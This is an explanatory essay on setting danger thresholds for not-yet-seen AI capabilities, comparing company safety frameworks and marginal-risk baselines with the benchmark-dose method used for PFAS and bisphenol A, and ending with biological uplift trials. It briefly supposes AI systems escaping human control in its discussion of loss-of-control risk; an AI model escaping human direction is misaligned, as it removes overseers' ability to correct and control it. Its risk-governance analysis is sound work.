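# How regulators should set danger thresholds for AI capabilities that have not yet appeared

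## What a danger threshold is and how it can become circular

A danger threshold for artificial intelligence is a level of capability or risk past which a developer must add stronger safeguards or stop. The idea entered official commitments in May 2024, when sixteen companies at the AI summit in Seoul promised to state the point at which severe risks from their models would become intolerable. Many developers have since published safety frameworks, which explain how they test their models and how they will respond to the results. Most of this work concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and much of it concerns capabilities those models did not yet have when the thresholds were written.

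A regulator setting a limit for a chemical can often study animals or people already exposed to it, but one setting a limit for next year's AI can study only this year's AI. A threshold based on this year's AI tends to move when the AI changes. The result is circular calibration, in which the models end up determining the threshold meant to judge them.

### Hazard, risk and three kinds of threshold

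International safety standards define a hazard as a source of potential harm, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) applies that definition to AI. A model that can explain how to make a nerve agent is a hazard even if nobody ever asks it to. Risk also takes into account the probability of the harm and its severity. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a company that, by releasing a system, accepts a 0.01% increase in the chance that someone acquires a biological weapon by following the system's instructions.

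A risk threshold directly limits the probability and severity of harm, whatever the model's abilities. For example, the threshold might be that the chance of criminals using the system to do a billion dollars of damage must not rise by more than one percentage point. Aviation regulators already set a limit of this kind: one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours.

A capability threshold is defined by what an AI system can do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, gives the example of a system that provides clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. A compute threshold counts the arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25, and a US executive order, since rescinded, used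 10^26.

Compute is easy to count but only loosely tied to harm, since a small model can be dangerous and a huge one harmless. People care about risk, but nobody can yet estimate it reliably for AI. Capability is easier to estimate than risk and more closely tied to harm than compute, and companies mostly use it for that reason. Ziosi and colleagues observe that a capability threshold usually captures the possibility of harm but leaves out context, such as who the attackers are, which makes the safeguards attached to it harder to justify. A capability threshold is only as good as the argument that connects the capability to the harm. Without that argument, whoever sets the threshold has to base it on something else, and an existing model is usually the most convenient choice.

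### Why the line has to come first

Regulators should set a threshold before the capability appears, rather than wait to measure it, mainly because safeguards take time to build. The Frontier Model Forum notes that protection against biological, chemical, nuclear and advanced cyber misuse may need significant resources and lead time before a release. A developer who starts building safeguards only once the capability appears must either hold the model back or release it unprotected.

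A release can also be final. A company can quickly withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. But as Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) point out in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, once a company publishes the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, copies spread and nobody can recall them. Companies also have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable in hindsight, Koessler and colleagues argue, and a limit written down in advance is harder to explain away.

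Testing takes longest when a model is near a threshold, which is when the result matters most. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), recounts how Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 under a stricter tier of protection while it was still working out whether the model had crossed the threshold that required it. The company explained that the closer a model comes to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine whether the model has crossed it.

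All this favours an early-warning threshold, set below the danger level. For models whose weights a developer plans to publish, Raman and colleagues suggest setting the threshold about halfway to the level of a human expert. They also suggest that developers act on a "substantial" increase in risk rather than wait for a "severe" one.

The drawback of setting thresholds early is that people know less when they set them. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic used to specify safeguards two levels beyond its current models, but gave this up in February 2026 as too rigid. That is a fair reason to leave the details of a safeguard open, but a much weaker reason to leave open the threshold that triggers it.

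### Four routes to circular calibration

The crudest way to set a danger threshold is to put it just above today's best model. Every model already on the market passes, and anything stronger gets closer scrutiny. Once a stronger model passes, it becomes the new best model and the threshold moves above it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends the most intensive testing, outside audit and monitoring for open-weight releases that exceed the best closed models. Under that rule, an open model that would have called for all of these measures in January can escape them in December, with no change in what it can do, because the closed models have improved. A moving threshold is a reasonable way to decide which models to test first, but it fails as a definition of danger.

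A threshold can also become circular through its baseline, which is what evaluators compare a new model with. If the baseline includes last year's AI, the new model appears to add less the better last year's AI was. In its framework, for example, Microsoft considers a model's "marginal capability uplift" over currently available tools, including open-weight models. Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task with a model's help. As the available tools improve, a model's measured uplift can shrink even though it gives the same help as before.

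Tests can also be circular, though this is harder to notice. Suppose an evaluator writes 200 questions about handling pathogens, discards the 150 that current models answer correctly, and declares that a score of 80% on the remaining 50 will count as dangerous. Today's models score zero because the evaluator removed every question they could answer. If next year's model scores 80%, it is better than today's models at questions they got wrong. The score is evidence that the model can help someone kill people only if those 50 questions cover the steps that stop real attackers, and the evaluator didn't select them for that. The 150 discarded questions might have covered those steps better. An evaluator can avoid this problem by starting from a threat scenario, listing the steps an attacker must complete, and writing the test from that list.

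The last route is to rewrite the definition as models come close. A distant threshold costs a company nothing, but when a model gets near it, the company has to pay for the safeguards. Williams and Freund describe one such change. Until February 2026, Anthropic had two successive thresholds for AI that does AI research. A model reached the lower one if it could do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, and Anthropic then had to make a written case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new policy kept a version of the higher threshold, a dramatic acceleration of progress, but dropped the lower one and the written case it required.

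Anthropic had a serious reason for the overhaul, since thresholds that trigger very costly measures or a pause give a company a motive not to admit it has reached them. The surviving definition was also tied to a fixed baseline, the pace of AI progress between 2018 and 2024, so the rewrite was not circular in the crude sense. But it did remove the earlier of two warnings.

### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

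Absolute risk is the total risk with a model, and marginal risk is that total minus the risk in a chosen baseline world. Nearly all the difficulty comes from the baseline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker's yearly chance of success depends on the best help available, and that a new model would raise it to 1.6%.

| Best help in the baseline | Chance of success | Risk the new model adds | When the baseline moves |
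|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.0% | 0.6 points | Never |
| The best models of 2023 | 1.1% | 0.5 points | Never |
| The company's last model | 1.4% | 0.2 points | With each of its own releases |
| A competitor's current model | 1.6% | None | With each rival release |

The same model adds more than half a point of risk, or nothing, and nobody has miscalculated.

A no-AI baseline is the clearest of these and needs the most data. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to build one from historical rates, case studies, incident reports and expert review, and then estimate how much risk language models add. The method works less well for loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human direction, because this cannot happen without AI. The baseline is therefore zero, and all of the risk counts as added risk.

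Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses a fixed past date for at least one threshold. Its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons is whether a well-funded team could do with the model what would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. A footnote defines "otherwise" as, for example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Later AI releases therefore cannot weaken the standard. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) objects that a frozen standard could handicap a careful developer whose rivals proceed with weaker safeguards, and that threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. At least on paper, a regulator can address the second objection fairly simply by updating everything in the baseline except the AI.

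A company can easily compare a new model with its own last one, because it has both. This comparison can show a sudden jump but not how far a series of small steps has led. Raman and colleagues reject it outright as a basis for releasing open-weight models, calling it "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy". Comparing with a competitor's model is an even stranger choice, because it lets the least careful company set the baseline.

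Even so, marginal risk is a useful measure. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so there is little evidence from which to estimate their absolute probability, and no experiment will reveal the yearly chance of a bioterrorist attack. A comparison can still be informative when the absolute numbers are unknown. For example, an experimenter can give one group a model and another group a search engine, then measure the difference between them.

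Marginal risk also reflects what a decision changes. If a capability is already easy to get elsewhere, withholding it from one more model disadvantages legitimate users and protects almost nobody. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Meta making the related point that judging a model by the outcomes it could bring about avoids reading too much risk into a capability alone. Anthropic adds a collective action argument that if one developer pauses while others continue without strong protections, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research at the frontier.

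Judging a new system's danger against existing ones has a respectable precedent. European transport regulation has a principle known as GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. But GAMAB allows no increase in danger, while the AI frameworks allow "small" increases, or ones that are not "meaningful". A new AI model is also added to those already in use, whereas a new railway system tends to replace an old one.

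### What the company policies say

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, reduce the choice of baseline to two options. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for instance one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Alaga and Chen reviewed the developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which baseline they used. A reader who does not know the baseline cannot interpret the result, because "no significant added risk" could describe the first row of the table above or the last.

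They worry most about a shift towards post-AI baselines, under which each model appears to add little risk while the combined risk from all models becomes unacceptable. They ask developers to state which baseline they use, be more open about the factors that drive risk, and prepare to reduce total risk by the time it is too high.

Williams and colleagues examined the competitor baseline. Of the thirteen organisations that had published a safety framework by October 2025, at least six referred to risk relative to competitors, openly or by implication: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Their clauses differ a lot. Microsoft and Amazon only compare their models with other available tools, which might include rival models. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", and in consultation with governments. By October 2024 Anthropic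 had relaxed this condition, requiring only that another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections.

OpenAI added its clause in April 2025, with more conditions than most. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company must first confirm that the risk landscape has really changed, admit the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully raise overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. The last condition is easy to meet when the rival has almost no safeguards, so the clause's strictness depends mainly on the judgement about overall risk.

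That judgement is hard to make. A company would need to know that the rival's model is as capable, although the evidence may be a press release, and that its protections are weaker, although rivals keep some of them secret. Then it would have to show that weakening its own protections would leave the total risk unchanged. For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues list three conditions for this: attackers know about the riskier model, they can switch to it easily, and they gain nothing from using two models together. They find the first two questionable and the third unlikely. For accidents, such as a chatbot giving dangerous health advice, the argument is weaker, because harm grows with the number of users. And if one poorly controlled model carries a 1% chance of escaping human control, two such models carry nearly 2%.

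Meta's version has a different problem, because it counts a model as "critical" only if a catastrophe would not occur without that particular model. If two companies release equally dangerous models, then on a literal reading neither is critical, since the attacker could always have used the other. Williams and colleagues compare this to asbestos law. A worker spends a career in five mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause the disease. Each mine owner can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some courts hold all of them liable. That seems right for AI as well, because a rule that excuses each contributor on the grounds that the others exist will excuse them all.

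Anthropic's current policy tries to address part of this criticism. The company commits to saying when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if its own contribution is small compared with everyone else's. When an argument from marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve the company's risk report.

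However, the starting point has moved the other way. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start with strong future safeguards and lower them if rivals fell short, but now starts with weaker ones and raises them if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. They still came to see the change fairly positively, because they prefer honesty about constraints to a promise the company would not have kept.

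### How small steps add up

Risk can compound even under a rule that sounds strict, such as one that no new model may be more than 10% riskier than the one before. If the risk starts at 1 in 1,000 per year, the rule allows 1.1 in 1,000 after one release, 1.21 in 1,000 after two, and 1.1ⁿ in 1,000 after *n*. The allowed risk has more than doubled by the eighth release and is 2.6 times the original by the tenth, even if every developer obeys the rule. Ten releases could take only ten months if six companies each release two models a year and measure each one against the latest model on the market.

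A sensible evaluator might also approve a step of about 10% without looking further. Raman and colleagues use a 10% rise on a single measure, such as accuracy, as their example of a detectable but not significant change. They want small rises to trigger closer study, and warn that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in risk.

Stating the allowance in percentage points slows the rise in risk but doesn't stop it. If each release may add 0.01 percentage points to an initial risk of 0.1%, ten releases double the risk to 0.2%. The rise stops only when the baseline is fixed. If every model must stay within 10% of the *original* risk, a second 10% increase breaks the rule.

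The same four questions therefore apply to any proposed threshold, whether for a chemical or an AI model. What anchor is it measured against, such as harm to people, a past date, a test score, or an existing model? Does that anchor move when AI improves? What data are needed to apply the threshold, and does anyone have them? How much time would people have to act between a model crossing the threshold and the point when harm could begin?

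## Benchmark dose: how European limits for PFAS were derived from measured harm

Toxicologists often base a limit on measured harm. They choose a small amount of damage, estimate the dose that causes it, and set the limit well below that dose. The benchmark-dose method is their most developed way of doing this. In 2020 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the EU on risks in food, used it to set a limit for PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals. *Risk to human health related to the presence of perfluoroalkyl substances* (Schrenk, Bignami and colleagues, 2020) explains how. The limit is based on antibody levels in one-year-old German children, so it doesn't change when a manufacturer brings out a new product.

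### The older method and its flaw

For decades, toxicologists looked for the highest dose that did no visible harm. Experimenters give several groups of animals different doses and compare each group with an unexposed one. The highest tested dose without a statistically significant adverse effect is the no-observed-adverse-effect level, or NOAEL. Regulators then divide the NOAEL by a safety margin, often 100, to get a limit for people.

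A small experiment can miss a large effect. Suppose that 3 of 10 animals fall ill at a dose of 100 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day (mg/kg/day), while all 10 unexposed animals stay well. If the chemical were harmless, all three sick animals would still be in the dosed group by chance about one time in ten, too often for the result to count as significant. The experimenter can therefore record 100 mg/kg/day as a no-effect dose even though 30% of the dosed animals fell ill. With 50 animals in each group and the same proportions, 15 dosed animals fall ill and no unexposed ones do. If the chemical were harmless, all 15 would be in the dosed group less than once in 100,000 experiments, so the dose now counts as harmful and the NOAEL drops to the next dose down.

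The weaker study therefore produces the laxer limit. *Benchmark dose (BMD) modeling* (2018), a review of the field, lists this among the NOAEL's main faults, because it discourages larger and better studies. An AI developer that tests whether its model helps people with dangerous biology has the same incentive to run a small trial, which will seldom find a significant effect.

The NOAEL also has to be one of the doses the experimenter chose. If the doses are 10, 100 and 1,000 and visible harm begins at 90, the NOAEL is 10. If even the lowest dose does harm, there is no NOAEL, and the regulator may have to start from that dose and add a further safety margin.

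A "no-effect" dose can still cause harm that a study fails to detect. *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2022), EFSA's current manual, puts the average size of this hidden effect across studies at close to 10% for outcomes an animal either has or doesn't have, such as a tumour, and 5% for outcomes on a sliding scale, such as organ weight. In a single study it can be larger. Toxicologists built their safety margins with this effect in mind, but its size varies from one study to the next and they don't usually calculate it.

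### From a curve to a limit

Toxicologists began to propose an alternative in the mid-1980s, and in 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published the first safe dose derived from it, for methylmercury. Analysts first choose an endpoint, the particular harm to count, such as liver tumours or a poor response to a vaccine. They usually look for the harm that appears at the lowest dose, and they need some reason to believe it matters for people.

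They then fix the benchmark response, a small increase in that harm over the unexposed group. For yes-or-no outcomes EFSA and the EPA both generally work with 10%. They measure the increase as extra risk:

extra risk = (P(d) − P(0)) / (1 − P(0))

Here P(d) is the share of animals with the harm at dose d, and P(0) is the share with it at no dose. The denominator is the share that would have stayed healthy without the dose. If 20% of unexposed rats and 28% of dosed rats develop a tumour, the difference is 8 percentage points. The extra risk is 0.08 / 0.80, or 10%, because the chemical gave tumours to one in ten of the rats that would otherwise not have had them.

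The third step is to fit a curve through the results for all the doses, including zero. For outcomes measured on a continuous scale, EFSA's manual offers sixteen candidate models, which combine eight curve shapes with two assumptions about how individual animals' results vary around the curve, and recommends averaging them. The curves are purely statistical and don't describe how the chemical acts in the body. Fitting them lets the analyst use the results from every group of animals and estimate the effect of doses between the ones tested.

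Suppose the fitted curve for some chemical is

extra risk = 1 − exp(−0.02d)

with d in mg/kg/day. To find the dose that produces an extra risk of 10%, set the right-hand side to 0.10. Then exp(−0.02d) = 0.90, and d = −ln(0.90) / 0.02, which is about 5.3 mg/kg/day. This is the benchmark dose, written BMD10 because the benchmark response is 10%.

Other curves would fit the same data almost as well, so the true benchmark dose could be lower. Analysts therefore calculate an interval around the benchmark dose and use its lower end, the BMDL, which the true dose has about a 95% chance of exceeding. If the BMDL here were 3.5 mg/kg/day, dividing it by an uncertainty factor of 100 to allow for gaps in the data would give a limit of 0.035 mg/kg/day, or roughly 2.5 mg a day for a 70 kg adult.

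Basing the limit on the lower end of the interval reverses the perverse incentive, because a company that wants a higher limit now has a reason to pay for more animals. With fewer animals, the interval widens, the lower end falls, and the limit gets stricter. The 2018 review illustrates this with two studies that find the same share of animals affected at 100 mg/kg/day. With 10 animals per group, the NOAEL is 100 and the BMDL is close to 50. With 50 animals per group, the NOAEL drops to 50 and the BMDL rises.

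The choice of benchmark response strongly affects the limit. On the same invented curve, a response of 5% corresponds to a dose of about 2.6 mg/kg/day, and 1% to about 0.5. An agency that chose 1% over 10% would make the limit roughly ten times stricter without any new data. However, 1% is not always the responsible choice, because few animal studies can detect so small an effect, and below the range of the data the answer depends mostly on which curve the analyst picked. According to *Benchmark dose (BMD) modeling*, 10% is at or near the smallest effect that most animal cancer studies can detect, while analysts typically use 1% for yes-or-no outcomes in studies of people. The 10% marks a point on the curve that the data can support, not an acceptable rate of harm, and the uncertainty factor then lowers the dose at that point to one that people can safely eat.

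### Where the factor of 100 comes from

The usual factor of 100 is the product of two factors of ten. The first is there in case people are more sensitive than the test animals, and the second because some people, such as infants or the sick, are more sensitive than others.

Toxicologists split the first ten again, into a factor of 4 for differences in how bodies absorb and clear a chemical and a factor of 2.5 for differences in how tissues react to it. Better data can then replace part of the allowance. If experimenters measure the level of a chemical in the animals' blood, rather than only the amount they ate, they no longer have to guess how a mouse's body handles it. Schrenk and colleagues therefore drop the factor of 4 when they use mouse studies of PFAS, which reduces the total factor from 100 to 25.

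These numbers are conventions about how much uncertainty to allow for, not findings about the chemical under review, and regulators can raise or lower them. Schrenk and colleagues, for example, add a factor of 3 when they consider a mouse study in which even the lowest dose did harm. Under EFSA's manual, the same factors apply to a NOAEL and a BMDL.

### From frozen blood to a weekly limit

Manufacturers have used PFAS since the middle of the last century in products such as water-repellent clothing, cookware and firefighting foam. Their carbon-fluorine bonds make them extremely durable. The body takes years to clear half of a dose of the most important ones, and mothers pass them to their babies in breast milk.

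The study behind the European limit used blood that researchers in Germany had taken from 101 healthy one-year-olds between 1997 and 1999 to look for effects of dioxins and similar pollutants. Eighty of the children had been breastfed for months, and the other 21 had been fed almost entirely on formula. The researchers froze the leftover samples at −80 °C. Two decades later, after EFSA had published a first opinion on PFAS in food, they thawed the samples and measured PFAS. Abraham, Mielke and colleagues (2020), in *Internal exposure to perfluoroalkyl substances (PFASs) and biological markers*, report that the breastfed children had on average 16.8 micrograms per litre of one such chemical, PFOA, compared with 3.8 in the formula-fed children.

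Children with more PFOA in their blood had made fewer antibodies after vaccination. Compared with the fifth of children who had the least PFOA, the fifth with the most had antibody levels that were 53% lower for diphtheria, 54% lower for tetanus and 86% lower for Hib, a bacterium that can cause meningitis. Neither the other pollutants nor the length of breastfeeding explained the pattern.

EFSA's panel took the combined blood level of four PFAS as the dose and the level of diphtheria antibodies as the endpoint. It set the benchmark response at a 10% reduction in antibodies, fitted its curves, and arrived at a BMDL of 17.5 nanograms per millilitre of blood serum. That is well within the range the researchers had observed, since the average levels of the four chemicals add up to about 12.5 in the formula-fed children and 35 in the breastfed ones.

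Food regulators need to know how much people can eat, so the panel converted the blood level into a daily intake, using a model of how PFAS build up in a woman's body and pass to her child. According to the model, a woman who breastfeeds for twelve months could eat up to 0.63 nanograms per kilogram of her body weight each day of her life until then without her baby's blood going above 17.5 nanograms per millilitre. By the age of 35 she would have 6.9 nanograms per millilitre in her own blood, well under half of what her baby would have at its first birthday. Because PFAS accumulate slowly and a single day's intake hardly matters, the panel expressed the limit per week: 7 × 0.63 = 4.4 nanograms per kilogram. For a woman weighing 60 kg, that is about a quarter of a microgram a week.

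The panel didn't divide by any uncertainty factor. The data came from people, so the panel didn't need to allow for differences between species. The people were also infants, whom the panel expected to be especially sensitive. And a weak response to a vaccine makes disease more likely but isn't itself a disease. Abraham and colleagues found no link between PFAS and the number of infections the children had caught in their first year.

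Many Europeans eat more PFAS than the limit allows. Average intake among adolescents and adults ranged from 3 to 22 nanograms per kilogram of body weight per week across the surveys, even when the panel counted undetectable amounts in food as zero. The highest of these averages is five times the limit.

### How much judgment remains

Several steps between the antibody data and the limit of 4.4 nanograms depended on choices that could have gone the other way. EFSA's default benchmark response for a continuous outcome such as an antibody level is 5%, but the panel used 10% because the children's responses varied so much. EFSA also prefers to average its models, and doing so gave a BMDL of 2.1, an eighth of the figure the panel adopted. The panel rejected the average because some computer runs had produced odd curves and because 2.1 was lower than the level in any child in the study. It used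 the lowest result from four individual models instead. These are good reasons, but the panel gave them after seeing the numbers. If intake is proportional to blood level, the rejected figure would have led to a weekly limit of around 0.5 nanograms.

The panel also treated the four chemicals as equally potent, although Abraham and colleagues had found a clear link to antibodies only for PFOA. They found no clear link for PFOS, which is more common in adults' blood. The panel had few alternatives, because it could not work out each chemical's potency from the data, and some animal studies suggested that PFOS was more potent than PFOA.

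Animal data could have produced a much stricter limit. In mice, the highest blood level of PFOS without an effect on the immune system was about 18 nanograms per millilitre, almost the same as the figure from the German infants. Applying the standard safety factors, which meant dividing by 25, would have given 0.72. The panel concluded that these factors were too cautious in this case and that the human data were a better guide. Japan's Food Safety Commission started from animal experiments but set much looser limits. Its assessment, *Per- and Poly-fluoroalkyl Substances (PFAS) (Chemicals and Contaminants)* (2025), allows 20 nanograms per kilogram of body weight per day of PFOS and the same amount of PFOA. For each chemical alone, that is about 32 times what EFSA allows for all four together.

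EFSA and the EPA both use the benchmark dose method, but with different settings. For outcomes measured on a continuous scale, EFSA defines the benchmark response as a percentage change, while the EPA suggests using the standard deviation, a measure of how much healthy individuals differ from one another. Suppose unexposed animals have an average antibody level of 100 with a standard deviation of 30. Under EFSA's default of 5%, the benchmark dose is the one that lowers the average to 95. With a benchmark of one standard deviation, it is the dose that lowers the average to 70. If the standard deviation were only 3, the EPA's approach would be stricter, because the average would only have to fall to 97. The EPA also prefers to pick a single well-fitting curve, while EFSA averages many. In 2022 EFSA moved to Bayesian statistics, which let analysts include what they knew before the experiment.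 The EPA has not yet made them its default.

The UK government's Committee on Toxicity (COT) warns in *Benchmark Dose Modelling in a UK Chemical Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) that these differences can lead to different limits for the same substance. The committee accepts that the benchmark dose is the more sophisticated method but advises using it alongside the NOAEL rather than in its place. Many existing studies used only a few dose groups, which suits the NOAEL but provides few points for fitting a curve. If harm appears only at the highest dose, the NOAEL may be the only option. Members also worried that analysts would run software they didn't understand, or choose studies that produce tidy curves over messier ones with more information.

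That last worry seems the most serious. A statistical interval describes only the uncertainty within a dataset, so it can't show whether the analyst chose the wrong data or the wrong harm.

### Bisphenol A and the choice of harm

Bisphenol A, an ingredient of some plastics and can linings, shows how much a limit can depend on which harm regulators base it on. EFSA reviewed it repeatedly, and Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) assessed it separately in 2023.

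| Year | Agency | Harm measured | Daily limit (nanograms per kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | EFSA | Lower body and organ weights in rats and mice | 50,000 |
| 2015 | EFSA (temporary) | Kidney changes in mice | 4,000 |
| 2021 | EFSA (draft) | More of one type of immune cell in mice | 0.04 |
| 2023 | EFSA | More of one type of immune cell in mice | 0.2 |
| 2023 | BfR | Lower sperm counts in rats | 200 |

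The first limit was a standard NOAEL calculation, 5 mg/kg divided by 100. The 2023 limit came from the benchmark-dose method and is 20,000 times stricter than the 2015 limit. In the study behind it, experimenters gave pregnant mice small amounts of bisphenol A in their drinking water and then examined their offspring's spleens. In the females, the share of Th17 cells, which play a part in inflammation, rose from about 1.2% without the chemical to 2.1% at the middle dose and 3.2% at the highest.

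EFSA calculated a BMDL of 530 nanograms per kilogram from these data and multiplied it by 0.0155 to convert the mouse dose into a human one. Lambré, Barat Baviera and colleagues (2023), in *Re‐evaluation of the risks to public health*, started from the resulting 8.2 nanograms per kilogram. They divided it by 50, which is the factor of 25 that remains after the conversion accounts for absorption and clearance, multiplied by an extra factor of 2. They added the extra factor because they estimated a 57–73% probability that some other harm begins at an even lower dose. This gave a limit of 0.16 nanograms per kilogram, which rounds to 0.2. Based on exposure estimates from 2015, the average diet exceeded this limit by a factor of hundreds or thousands.

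The European Medicines Agency and several other regulators objected in writing, according to *European Medicines Agency Conflicts With the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA)*, an article that defends the new limit as clearly supported by the evidence. The BfR's limit was a thousand times higher.

*Controversy on health-based guidance values for bisphenol A* (Leist, Buettner and colleagues, 2024), written for the German Research Foundation's food safety commission, sets out the case against the mouse study. Nobody has shown that extra Th17 cells in a mouse's spleen lead to disease, or that the same increase happens in people. No independent laboratory had repeated the result, and the raw data were unavailable. The experimenters did not say what was in the animals' feed, and many feeds contain soy compounds that can affect these cells. A large US research programme that used much higher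 doses of bisphenol A found no sign of inflammation. EFSA also had to use a benchmark response of 40%, far above the usual 5%, and a smaller one would have made the limit even stricter.

EFSA answers that Th17 cells are central to inflammatory and autoimmune conditions, and that several other immune measurements in animals pointed the same way. That is a reason to investigate further, but the critics make the stronger case against basing a limit on this one experiment. Their criticism doesn't justify the old limit, however. Even the BfR's figure is 20 times stricter than EFSA's from 2015, and it falls in the middle of the range European adults were estimated to eat.

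The agencies' dispute was almost entirely about which change in an animal's body counts as harm, a question that fitting a curve to the data cannot settle. A regulator who uses this method for AI should expect the same argument and have it before anyone does the calculations.

### Why the limit stays put, and what that costs

EFSA's limits for bisphenol A changed a lot because scientists started counting a subtler harm, not because people were eating more of the chemical. A benchmark dose depends on the health of a group without exposure and a fixed amount of harm above that baseline, neither of which industry can change by selling more. EFSA could therefore set limits for both PFAS and bisphenol A that many Europeans already exceeded. A regulator who sets an AI threshold just above today's best model can never conclude that this model is already too dangerous.

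Abraham and colleagues detected PFOA and PFOS in all 101 children, including those who had never been breastfed. When a chemical has spread everywhere, there is no unexposed group to measure, so the analyst has to estimate the response at zero exposure from the dose-response curve.

EFSA ran into this problem with children in the Faroe Islands, whose antibody levels also fell as their PFAS levels rose. Its first analysis, in 2018, compared them with the tenth of children who had the lowest exposure. Outside experts objected that it should have estimated the response at zero exposure. The objection was reasonable, because if everyone's exposure rises, so does that of the least exposed tenth, and the same amount of damage looks smaller. An AI developer that measures a new model against the best models already on sale makes the same mistake. But when the panel tried to extend the curve to zero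 in 2020, the children's levels were so far above zero that the interval became too wide to use. The panel had to return to the older method and record a no-effect level of 27 nanograms per millilitre.

So a regulator who wants a fixed baseline should collect the data while unexposed people still exist. The German limit was possible only because someone had kept the blood samples for twenty years and because formula-fed babies happened to provide a low-exposure group.

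The larger drawback is that people or animals must be exposed before regulators can fit a curve. A new pesticide can be tested on laboratory animals before it goes on sale. For PFAS, the decisive evidence came from infants exposed through breast milk, and the limit arrived roughly seventy years after manufacturers began using the chemicals. The limit also works slowly, because a woman who cuts her intake today will carry much of what she has already absorbed for years and will pass some of it on to her children.

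Regulators can't calculate a benchmark dose for an AI capability that no model has yet, because no group has been exposed to it. Food regulators have other ways to set limits for untested substances, but those don't rest on measured harm from the substance itself. AI regulators can still follow the benchmark-dose method's order of steps. EFSA can specify the harm, and how large an increase in it will count, before it has any data. An AI regulator can do the same, and can plan the measurements in advance for the first model that makes them possible.

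## Biological uplift: can AI assistance be treated like a dose?

Nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, but experimenters can measure how much existing models help people with biology. In an uplift trial, they give everyone the same task, let some people use an AI model and the internet and others only the internet, and compare the results. These trials produce the closest thing in AI to the dose-response data that toxicologists use, so biological uplift is the fairest place to test the benchmark-dose method.

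### What the companies compare their models with

Anthropic sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree, to make or obtain weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" and use them. The higher one covers novel weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. Anthropic revised the higher threshold in May 2026 to better fit the threat it had in mind, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). The higher threshold uses the 2023 baseline, but the policy states no baseline for the lower one, which a weaker model could reach.

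OpenAI's equivalent is a level it calls "High". A model reaches this level if it can provide "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables a novice with basic relevant training to create a known biological or chemical threat, according to the definition quoted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 version. The assistance is compared with "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021", the year before ChatGPT's release. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks of a High model before releasing it. For a model at the next level, "Critical", it must also do so during development.

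Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets its main threshold at the point where AI help to "low to medium resourced actors" leads to "additional expected harm at severe scale". "Additional" means relative to a baseline without generative AI. The April 2026 version also has a lower level for attacks that would do significant but not severe harm.

Once a model has crossed the threshold, however, Google may consider what other public models can do when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It reasons that if those models are just as capable and have weaker safeguards, releasing its own probably adds little risk. The threshold is therefore measured against a fixed baseline, but the decision about what to do after a model crosses it can depend on which other models are public at the time.

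Even so, a baseline of 2021, 2023 or a world without generative AI will not move when somebody releases a better model. The companies have mostly chosen what a toxicologist would call the unexposed group, but they have not chosen the benchmark response, which here would be the size of the permitted rise. None of their thresholds gives a number for it. They use words such as "significantly", "meaningful" and "severe", which leave whoever reads the test results to decide how large a rise to permit.

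### What the trials found

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports one of the first large trials. The company recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half of each group could also use GPT-4. Participants had up to five hours to answer five research questions, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Graders scored the answers without knowing who had used the model. On a 10-point scale of accuracy, average scores were higher with GPT-4 by 0.88 points among the experts and 0.25 among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

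The experts appear to have gained more, but they also had a special version of GPT-4 that answered risky questions directly. The trial can't show whether their larger gain came from their training or from the model's lack of refusals.

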